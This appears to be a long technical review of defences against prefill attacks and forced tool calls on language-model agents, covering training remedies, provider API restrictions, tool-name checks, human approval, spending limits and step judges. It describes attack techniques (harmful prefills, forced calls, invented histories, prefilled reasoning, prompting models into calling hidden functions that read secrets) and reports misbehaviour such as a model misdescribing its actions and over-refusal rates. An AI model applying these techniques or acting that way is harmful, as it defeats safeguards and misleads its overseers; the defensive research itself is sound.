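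$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{1:k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The second term pairs ordinary requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that its other behaviour stays the same. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero in half of the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

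They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful examples of this kind, together with the ordinary ones. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the HEx-PHI requests:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's answers to ordinary requests hardly got worse. They beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That test doesn't measure unnecessary refusals, but *Any-Depth Alignment* later did. Recovery training made a Llama 2 model refuse more harmless requests. It didn't have this effect on Gemma-2-9B, which refused 12.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest test set, down from 14.0%.

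The protection fades as the prefill gets longer. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the retrained Gemma model refused 47% to 61% of the time on four benchmarks. The original model refused about 1% of the time or less, so this is a large improvement, but it is still far from safe. Qi and colleagues' examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, so a 500-token prefill is well beyond what their recipe covers. The training was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

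None of these tests involved tools. A forced tool call is a short opening, so its length may matter less than its format, which a refusal in prose would break. The equivalent training for agents would use trajectories in which a harmful call has already run and the next message is a refusal, so at best the model would learn to refuse after the harmful call had run.

### Protecting the first tokens from fine-tuning

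Qi and colleagues' second remedy accepts that alignment is shallow and guards the few tokens that hold it. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the customer's examples. The modified version multiplies the push at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

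where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how fast it shrinks. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is about 0.02 if it is the third token of the reply and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth. Fine-tuning can therefore change the later part of a reply freely but can barely change how it starts.

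After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 88.9% of requests, compared with 4.6% after fine-tuning with the modified method. The modified method also made harmless fine-tuning safer. Ordinary training on a set of dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the modified method raised it to only 3.2%. Qi and colleagues measured the loss in task performance, but not any increase in refusals. The loss was small in most cases, though the Llama model reached 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7% when trained on a set of mathematics problems.

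This method should do nothing against a forced tool call, because it protects the tokens that the forced call replaces. It also depends on the provider running the fine-tuning, since people who fine-tune an open-weight model themselves can use the ordinary method.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking changes the model's activations on harmful text and does not prescribe any particular words. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes the training. If $a_{\text{old}}$ stands for the original model's activations on a piece of harmful text and $a_{\text{new}}$ for those of the model in training, the training reduces

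$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a_{\text{new}} \cdot a_{\text{old}}}{\lVert a_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{old}}\rVert}\right)$$

This term is zero once the new activations have nothing in common with the old ones. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. When the retrained model is partway through harmful text, even if someone else wrote the start, it tends to produce nonsense or a refusal. The researchers found it useful to remove the harmful requests from the training examples, leaving only the harmful answers, so that the change depends on the reply.

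Circuit breaking reduced the success rate of text prefills from 84.9% to 3.3% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 95.0% to 4.9% against a Mistral model of similar size. The activations began to change while the model was still processing the prefill.

The researchers then added examples of harmful function calls to the training and tested the Llama model on 100 requests for harmful actions. When the model had to begin its reply with the name of a function, circuit breaking reduced compliance by 83% to 84% compared with the baselines. The model also kept its score on a standard test of function calling. This is the best evidence that training can help against a forced call.

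This evidence is still limited. The model is small and dates from 2024, and, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, the test tracked refusals only on the first turn, so it can't show what the model would do after a harmful call had run. Nonsense is also a less reliable safeguard in a tool call than in a chat. If the model fills an email with gibberish, the victim receives gibberish, but a function that needs no arguments can do its damage anyway.

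The drawback was a moderate rise in refusals. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama chat model and from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral chat model.

### Checking again partway through a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* adds a check while the model writes, without changing its parameters. At intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, the software copies the reply so far and adds the tokens that normally open an assistant message. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens in the copy. If these new tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the real reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the model continue. A second version applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted tokens instead of having the model write in the copy.

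After a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time on the four benchmarks with the first version of the check, and at least 99.7% of the time with the probe. The first version also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate from less than 25% after a 100-token prefill to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens.

For Gemma, the first version wrongly stopped 6.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 0.4% for the probe. Each use of the probe took about 25 milliseconds. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the check off, so it protects only models that a provider or another operator runs.

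The researchers tested text prefills and jailbreak prompts but not tool calls. For future work, they suggest inserting the tokens just before an agent executes an action. This could work better against forced calls than the training remedies, because the check happens outside the reply, so the model doesn't need room in the required format to refuse. But they trained the probe on conversations, and a harmful tool call can look much more ordinary than a harmful paragraph.

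### Letting the defender pick the first token

A defender can also control how a reply begins. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected 72 refusals from each of several models and recorded the first token of each refusal. For every model, at least 86% of refusals began with "I", and for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of them did. Their method draws the first token of every reply from the distribution of first tokens in these refusals, so it is almost always "I", and then lets the model write normally. "I" also works for harmless requests, because the reply can continue as an offer to help.

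Gu and colleagues tested the method against eight jailbreak attacks. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate of the optimised-string attack fell from 98% to 0%, but an attack that hides the request inside another task still worked 46% of the time, down from 100%. Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 12.0% to 20.8% for Gemma-2-9B and by no more than two percentage points for the three other models. The method also interfered with tasks that need a strict format. Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems, down from 72.0%, even after the researchers removed the extra prose. Forcing four tokens instead of one made the Llama 2 model only slightly safer, and its answer quality fell 23.5% below the undefended model's, compared with about 1.5% with one token.

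All eight attacks were in the prompt, so the results don't cover prefills or forced calls. The method can't work against either, because the attacker and the defender would both need to set the same token. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that opening with "I" also conflicts with a format that requires pure JSON, the notation that many tool calls use. The method might help an agent that is free to choose whether to call a tool, since a reply that opens with "I" must contain some prose before the first call, which could be a refusal, but this hasn't been tested.

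### Judging the request before the first call

In an agent, the most useful time to refuse is before anything has happened. Andriushchenko and colleagues added three kinds of instruction to the system prompt for AgentHarm's tasks. The table shows refusal rates for two of them. The ReAct prompt asks the agent to reason and plan before acting, and the refusal prompt encourages it to refuse harmful requests:

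| Model | Attack | Standard prompt | ReAct prompt | Refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 48.9% | 61.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | Template | 13.6% | 13.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 85.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Template | 16.7% | 13.3% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | None | 1.1% | 10.6% | 32.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Template | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ReAct prompt raised refusals for all three models when there was no attack, but it gave no protection against the jailbreak template. Claude's harm score under the template was slightly higher with ReAct (73.1%) than without it (68.7%). Planning a task is different from asking whether to do it, and an agent that has accepted a harmful task can plan it competently. The refusal prompt addresses harm directly and worked much better for GPT-4o and Claude. However, the researchers tuned their template without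 this prompt and suspect that a better template exists.

These comparisons cover only harmful tasks, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the models would refuse. They also don't include forced calls, which on a system like Anthropic's would remove the written reasoning altogether.

### Training an explicit decision

*ShallowDefend* trains the model to judge requests, rather than only prompting it to do so. Before every reply, the model writes one line on what the user really wants and whether it could cause harm, then one line with its decision to comply or refuse. The researchers reason that if a few early tokens determine the rest of a reply, the defender should put a safety decision in those tokens.

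The training uses conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages, mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. In the simpler version, the reward for the final turn is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the decision matches the known label and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers don't need a judge model, because they know in advance which conversations are harmful. Without the condition about empty replies, a model could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing.

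The average share of safe replies on five benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The prompt without training raised it to only 66.3% and 71.8%. The decision line mattered most. A Llama model trained without it was less safe against human attackers than the undefended model.

The training also made both models refuse harmless requests much more often. Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. After training, both models refused more than half of a second set of harmless requests, which were meant to provoke needless refusals.

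The researchers also overwrote the decision to see whether the reply would follow it. When they inserted "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they inserted "comply", the trained models still gave far more safe replies than the untrained ones, so training had changed more than the decision. They then kept a "refuse" decision and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the protection from the untrained models. The trained Llama model resisted longer prefills and weakened gradually, but with longer prefills the trained Qwen model did about as badly as the untrained one.

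*ShallowDefend* explicitly excludes attackers who can write into the model's messages, and it tests only chat. A forced tool call would replace the assessment and the decision, so the defence would never start.

*RAPO* (2026) argues that a one-sentence safety judgement is unreliable against complex attack prompts, especially when the model then reasons at length about other things.

### When the attacker writes the reasoning

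Reasoning before acting helps only if the reasoning is the model's own, but OpenAI's gpt-oss models are unusually good at recovering from reasoning prefilled by an attacker. Struppek and colleagues seldom succeeded when they prefilled the larger model's reasoning, but nearly always succeeded when they made it skip reasoning altogether.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab spent about 15 hours attacking the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, partly by imitating its reasoning. They found it exceptionally robust, but with retries and different wordings they eventually got harmful replies to every request they attempted by hand and to about 85% of those in an automated test. Some of the model's reasoning began with a plan to comply and ended in a refusal. In one case, the plan to comply lasted to the end of the reasoning, but the model still refused in its reply. The researchers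 think OpenAI may have trained the model to resist tampering with its reasoning, but they inferred this only from its outputs.

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports strong resistance in Claude Haiku 4.5 as well, and suggests that the model may be noticing the inserted text. Resistance alone is weak evidence of that, because in earlier tests with inserted preferences, whether a model resisted an insertion was almost unrelated to whether it detected one.

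Peng and colleagues deliberately taught this kind of recovery with a method called RECAP. They started some of the model's training attempts with flawed reasoning taken from other models, which argued for helping with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. The reward depended on the final answer, so the model had to depart from the flawed reasoning to earn it. Training updated the model only on the tokens it wrote itself, so it didn't learn to produce the flawed reasoning.

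Adding these prefills to reinforcement learning improved safety by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreak prompts, compared with the same training without them, across two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Helpfulness on harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals also rose by 7.8%, presumably because the models had practised overruling excessive caution too. Mathematical ability didn't change much. The gains persisted when Peng and colleagues repeatedly reset the reasoning to a harmful opening.

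A model rewarded only for its final answer can still reason through something harmful and then refuse. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a reward for the reasoning. The added reward would matter in a chat where an attacker can read the reasoning. In an agent, the tool calls matter more, and neither method's tests involved tools.

A model that has learned to correct bad reasoning can do so only if it can generate more reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that some recent Qwen3 models mostly ignored an end-of-reasoning marker and reasoned anyway. A mask that allows only a tool call would prevent this.

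### Making refusal a tool call

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to refuse by calling a tool. At each step of their method, MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan and then an optional safety check, which covers matters such as harm and whether the action can be undone. The agent then calls an ordinary tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool, which records a reason and ends the run.

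The training scores whole trajectories. For each of roughly 2,000 tasks, some harmful and some not, the agent makes four attempts, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt's main score is

$$\mathcal{R}(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathcal{P}(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and discourage long turns. As an invented example, suppose one attempt refuses at once, one refuses after a harmful call, and two finish the harmful task. If the judge prefers earlier refusals and rates the last two equally, the scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A judge that only labelled each attempt acceptable or unacceptable might give the late refusal the same score as the completed tasks, and the agent would learn nothing from having stopped.

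The table shows AgentHarm results before and after training:

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% → 9% | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9% → 8% | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 6% → 9% | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2% → 3% | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer on these tasks. Phi-4, which refused 43% of harmless tasks before training, became more useful but somewhat less safe. The size of Qwen2.5's improvement is uncertain because its harm score ranged from 3% to 15% across six repeated training runs, though all six scores were below the untrained model's 18%.

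Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the prompt and the refusal tool without any training. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 31% to 7% and GPT-5's from 11% to 6%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from zero to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. The harm scores are a better guide than the reported rise in refusals of harmful tasks, from zero to more than 90%, which is probably misleading. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of tasks in the original AgentHarm study, so the zero may only mean that an agent without a refusal tool couldn't register a refusal.

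Part of the improvement came from the separate safety check. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 with the refusal tool but without the check, it refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. It also refused fewer harmless tasks, 7% instead of 15%.

We can learn fairly little from these results about stopping after a bad start. By the formula used earlier, the trained Qwen2.5 model's harm score in the AgentHarm runs it refused was only about 2% to 4%, so it usually refused before doing much. Tests with hostile instructions in tool results are more relevant, because the danger appears partway through the run. In those tests, the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 33% for Qwen2.5 and from 30% to 18% for Qwen3-30B, but rose from 28% to 39% for Phi-4.

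### Would a refusal tool survive a forced call?

Agarwal and colleagues' main experiments didn't include forced calls, but the rules of constrained decoding show what a refusal tool could do. If a setting requires some call without naming one, the refusal tool is among the allowed choices. Let $p_r$ be the probability that the model would call the refusal tool and $p_o$ the probability that it would call any other tool. Under the mask, the chance that it begins with a refusal is

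$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + p_o}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would refuse in prose 98% of the time and call some tool 2% of the time. If it has been trained to usually choose the refusal tool for harmful requests, it might call that tool 1.5% of the time and other tools 0.5%, so it would refuse 75% of the time under the mask. A model that has learned to refuse only in prose might call the refusal tool 0.1% of the time and other tools 1.9%, so it would refuse 5% of the time under the mask. Adding a refusal tool may therefore do little unless the model has learned to use it.

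An agent can refuse this way immediately, because its first call is the refusal. This also lets the agent stop when the setting requires a call on every turn, provided the software ends the run after a refusal. But a forced call can suppress both the plan and the safety check that MOSAIC places before each action. The fall from 87% to 59% without a separate check suggests that losing both would weaken the agent, perhaps by more, since the agent in that experiment could still write a plan.

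If the setting requires a particular tool, the model cannot begin with the refusal tool, however it was trained. It can then refuse only in the arguments, if they have room for text, or in its next message.

A refusal tool also works only if the developer includes it in the list of tools. A developer who wants a harmful call can leave it out, so the tool mainly protects against misuse by users or third parties in applications where the developer forces calls for reliability.

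## What can providers and application builders do?

Providers can reject requests that prefill a reply or force a tool call, and Anthropic now rejects both on its newest models. Application builders can check each tool call before their software runs it, which works no matter how the model came to make the call. Each of these measures misses some attacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip them.

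### Anthropic's restrictions on prefills and forced calls

In October 2025, Anthropic allowed prefills only when extended thinking, Claude's separate reasoning phase, was off. Anthropic removed them altogether with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and later models reject them too. Earlier models still accept them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still counts among the current models.

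The rules on forced calls changed less steadily. Most models accepted them as long as thinking was off. Mythos Preview, an invitation-only model announced in April 2026, rejected them. Fable 5 accepted them in June, and then Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rejected them in September. All the models in this table reject prefills:

| Model | Forced tool calls | Check for edited history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepted with thinking off | No |
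| Claude Mythos Preview | Rejected | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | Accepted | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Rejected | New accounts only |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Rejected | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected | New accounts only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rejected | All accounts |

Anthropic gives practical reasons for both restrictions. It says its models now follow instructions well enough that most tasks that once used a prefill no longer need one. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that thinking is always on for the new models and that a forced call would skip it. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse.

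Rejecting forced calls also improves safety, because the model can again reason and refuse before it acts. Reasoning first seems to matter. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when thinking was disabled or its effort setting was low. That finding comes from an automated audit, not a test of forced calls, but a forced call also skips the reasoning.

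Restricting forced tool calls removes the guarantee that the model will act, but much of the pressure to act remains. A developer can still tell the model in words to use a tool, which greatly reduced refusals in some of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested.

### What developers lost

Developers mainly lose the guarantee that the model will call a tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the example of a program that summarises a note and records the summary with a tool. On Fable 5, the request could force a call to that tool. On Fable 5.1, the developer leaves the choice to the model, adds a sentence asking it to call the tool, and turns on strict mode. Strict mode ensures that any call fits the schema, but the model can still answer in prose.

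According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 reliably follows instructions to call a tool. That should be good enough for most programs, since a developer can send the request again if the model doesn't make the call. But organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use strict mode on Fable models, so they have to rely on the instruction alone.

The change also broke programs that didn't use Anthropic's setting directly. LiteLLM's software, which lets one program work with many providers, translates OpenAI's "required" setting into Anthropic's equivalent. A request with that setting that worked on Fable 5 therefore fails on Fable 5.1, even if the program hasn't changed.

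Prefills had several uses, and Anthropic suggests a different replacement for each. Developers who used them to get a particular format can use structured outputs. Those who wanted to skip introductory phrases can ask for that in the system prompt, and those who wanted to resume an interrupted answer can quote its last words in a new user message. Some developers used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals, which is the same technique as a prefill attack but used for a harmless purpose. Anthropic advises them to write a clear request, because its models are now better at judging when to refuse.

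### Checking that the history is unchanged

Anthropic's newest restriction is a check on the conversation history. When Claude reasons before a reply, the API returns the reasoning to the developer as an encrypted thinking block, which the developer sends back with the next request so that Claude can draw on it. The API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the messages before the block haven't changed since Claude wrote it, and returns an error if they have.

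For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. For Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts.

The abuse here is illicit distillation, or training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt the block and print its reasoning. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and the models they train can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

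The check also hinders some attacks that rely on false histories. In the attack from *Beyond the Prompt*, the attacker replaces a refusal with an invented tool call. If the attacker then sent back a thinking block from later in the conversation, the API would detect the edit.

However, the check protects the thinking blocks, not the history itself. A developer can have the API drop the affected blocks and accept the request with the edited messages in place. If a history contains no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to check. Anthropic still accepts assistant messages anywhere except at the end of the conversation, so a developer can also invent whole turns. UK AISI's sabotage tests included histories of roughly this kind, with the earlier reasoning removed and only the actions left.

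Anthropic calls an invented message of this kind a full-turn prefill, and considers it less powerful than an unfinished message that the model has to complete. Its audit of Opus 4.6 measured only full-turn prefills, because users can no longer send the unfinished kind. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to full-turn prefills than Opus 4.5.

A second check ties thinking blocks to the account that produced them. If an unlinked account sends one to Fable 5.2, the API removes the block and continues with the request. Anthropic says that without this check, someone could extract private information that the blocks in a leaked transcript may contain, and distillers could keep using old transcripts after losing an account.

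These checks cause more trouble for honest developers than the ban on prefills does. Many programs shorten old messages to save space, insert a reminder and delete it later, or change the list of tools partway through, all of which now count as edits. An image link that leads to a different file the second time also counts. Anthropic offers replacements, such as summaries made on its own servers, tool changes added as new messages, and system messages that apply for one turn. Developers can avoid most errors by adding to the conversation without changing earlier messages.

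### Other providers and open weights

Other large providers haven't followed Anthropic on forced calls. In September 2026, OpenAI still let developers require the model to call a tool, either any tool or a specific one. It also offers two settings that reduce risk, one that restricts the model to some of the tools in its list and one that limits it to a single call per reply.

In November, OpenAI told developers to send a reasoning model's reasoning back along with the results of its tool calls, and referred them to advice on keeping the history that produced that reasoning.

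Google still has its ANY mode, which forces a call. But according to Google's *Thought signatures*, requests to Gemini 3 fail if the first function call in any step of the current turn lacks a signature. This should make it harder to insert an invented call into the current turn. The rule doesn't cover calls from earlier turns.

DeepSeek accepts prefills in its beta API. Mistral allowed forced calls in 2024, when the AgentHarm researchers used them. An attacker who will accept any capable model can therefore choose a provider with looser rules.

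These rules do not bind people who run open-weight models on their own machines, because their requests never reach a provider that could reject them. These users can also remove every other check in this section.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for other people controls the server, so it can reject prefills and forced calls, as Anthropic does. Its customers can't switch these restrictions off.

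### Checking that the tool was on the list

The simplest check outside the model is to confirm that each tool it calls is one it was given. Czapla (2026), in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, describes what can happen without this check. A Claude 4.5 model called a note-adding function that wasn't on its list of tools. The function existed elsewhere in the software, so the software ran it and added a note.

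Czapla then reproduced the problem on purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 had only a tool for reading web pages, but it called a hidden function for reading secrets after a message mentioned that function. In another demonstration, Claude Sonnet had permission only to list issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it called a different function and retrieved the account's email address. Gemini and Grok models did similar things in more artificial setups.

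The model usually declined, and adding an exclamation mark to one message changed the result. This makes the fault hard to find by testing. A builder might try a hidden function several times, see the model refuse each time, and wrongly conclude that something is enforcing the list.

The fault matters most for attacks by third parties. A common precaution is to deny every agent at least one of three abilities, which are reading private data, reading untrusted content and sending information out. But if the software will run any function the model names, planted text can get around this precaution just by persuading the model to name a function the agent wasn't given.

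The repair takes a few lines of code. Before running a call, the software checks whether the tool's name is in the list of tools for that request, and returns an error if it isn't. Strict mode can also block such calls during decoding, but when Czapla tried Anthropic's version in February 2026, it allowed at most 20 strict tools. With 15 tools, it took about a minute to prepare and doubled the response time.

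A name check does not prevent the harmful use of a permitted tool. Every forced call in AgentHarm would pass the check, because the tools for each harmful task were on the list of permitted tools. The jailbreak function would also pass, because the attacker adds it to that list.

### Holding a call for approval

A builder can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. For example, if a shop's support agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds, the builder can let lookups run immediately but require a staff member to approve each refund.

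A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model calls the lookup tool, and the software runs it and returns an order for one kettle at £30. The model then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The software stores this call without running it. A staff member sees the tool's name, the order number and the £30, next to the order record from the shop's own database. If the staff member approves, the software runs exactly the call it stored and adds the result to the conversation, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the staff member declines, the software doesn't run the call and reports the refusal instead.

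The details on the approval screen should come from the call and the database, not from the model's description of what it is doing, which can be misleading, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview. The approval should cover only that exact call, so if the model changes the amount, the new call needs a new approval.

Even if a setting had forced the model to open with the refund call, the refund would still have waited. During the pause, the software can send a new message asking the model to review the held call, without forcing any part of its reply. If the model refuses then, the refusal comes in time to stop the payment.

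OpenAI lets developers set an approval policy on tools that connect through MCP, and the policy can pause a program until someone approves the call. Builders who write their own approval step need to hold every call that requires approval, because a model can issue several calls in one reply.

Approval fails in several kinds of attack:

- If the attacker only wants harmful text in the arguments, no risky action takes place, so there is nothing to approve.
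- If the malicious user is also the person who approves the calls, that person will approve them.
- In a loop of status checks, each call is harmless and reversible, so the software never asks.
- In a chain such as the one in *STAC*, the last step may look routine. A person who sees a request to delete some old ZIP files may well agree, unless the screen also shows that one of them holds the only copy of a document.

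People also get tired of approving tool calls. If 200 calls a day need approval and nearly all are harmless, staff will probably stop reading them, so builders should require approval only for the few tools that can do lasting damage.

### Limits on calls and spending

Limits work best against attacks that waste resources. Since August 2026, developers who run agents on Anthropic's infrastructure have been able to set a spending limit for each session. When a session reaches its limit, it pauses and makes no new model requests until someone changes or removes the limit.

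Anthropic's task budgets, which date from April, show the model a countdown of the tokens it has left. The model tries to finish in time, but the limit is only advisory. This can save money on ordinary jobs, but it is a weak control against an attacker, because whatever made the model keep going might also make it ignore the countdown.

A hard limit can greatly reduce the cost of a loop. In the invented loop from earlier, the model read 10.35 million tokens over 200 steps, compared with 15,000 over five. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, the long loop would cost about $83 and the short one 12 cents, not counting the text the model writes. A $5 budget would stop the loop after about 46 steps. With caching, the model rereads old text at $0.20 per million tokens, so all 200 steps would cost only about $3 and the budget would not stop the loop.

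A spending limit can therefore miss a loop that costs little in model usage but a lot for the service it calls. Limiting the number of calls to any one tool would help. In the *OverServe* attack, most calls went to the attacker's tool, so a limit of five calls to it would have removed most of the waste. However, such a limit could also interrupt legitimate tasks that need many calls to one tool, such as editing a hundred files.

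Limits like these don't prevent short attacks, because an agent can send a threatening email or delete a folder with one call that costs less than a cent.

### Judging each step before it runs

A separate model or classifier can also judge what the agent is about to do. The earliest it can do so is before the agent's model has produced any output. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let companies on its Enterprise plan test a system that sends each prompt to their own security server, which allows or denies the prompt before it reaches Claude. Like Kwon's probe on the request, this check is unaffected by a prefill or forced call but can miss harm that appears later in a run.

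Fable 5 and its successors also have safety classifiers, which on Fable 5 read both the request and the reply as the model writes it. When a classifier declines a request, the API reports the refusal, so this works even when a forced format leaves the model no room to refuse. At Fable 5's launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A fraudulent payment or an abusive email fits none of these categories, so builders need their own judge for those.

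A judge that reads each proposed call comes closest to the action, but its mistakes add up over a long run. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $f$, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would interrupt about 40% of harmless runs with 50 calls and 87% of those with 200. If it judged only the calls that could do lasting damage, and a run had three of them, it would interrupt about 3% of harmless runs. Judging fewer calls also saves time, although the probe from *Any-Depth Alignment* would add only about five seconds to a run of 200 calls.

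Detection rates can mislead for a related reason. Suppose a judge catches each harmful call 90% of the time, again independently, and an agent attempts five. The judge's detection rate per run would be close to 100%, but in one run out of ten it would miss the first harmful call. Flagging a later call would not prevent that first one, just as a delayed refusal would not. Builders should measure how often a guard stops the first harmful call, not just how often it flags a bad run.

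The judge's input matters as much as its accuracy. The judge needs to read the whole trajectory to catch a chain of tool calls like the one in *STAC*, but this takes more compute and exposes the judge to text that an attacker may have planted in a tool result. Reading the whole trajectory also doesn't help if nothing in it looks harmful, as in the *Beyond Max Tokens* attacks.

A false record of earlier calls could mislead a judge that relies on the conversation the developer sends. If the attacker is a user or a third party, the builder can catch invented calls by comparing the conversation with a separate log of the calls the software actually ran. A developer who invents the history also controls that log, so only the provider could catch the invented calls, by comparing the conversation with its own records of what the model wrote.
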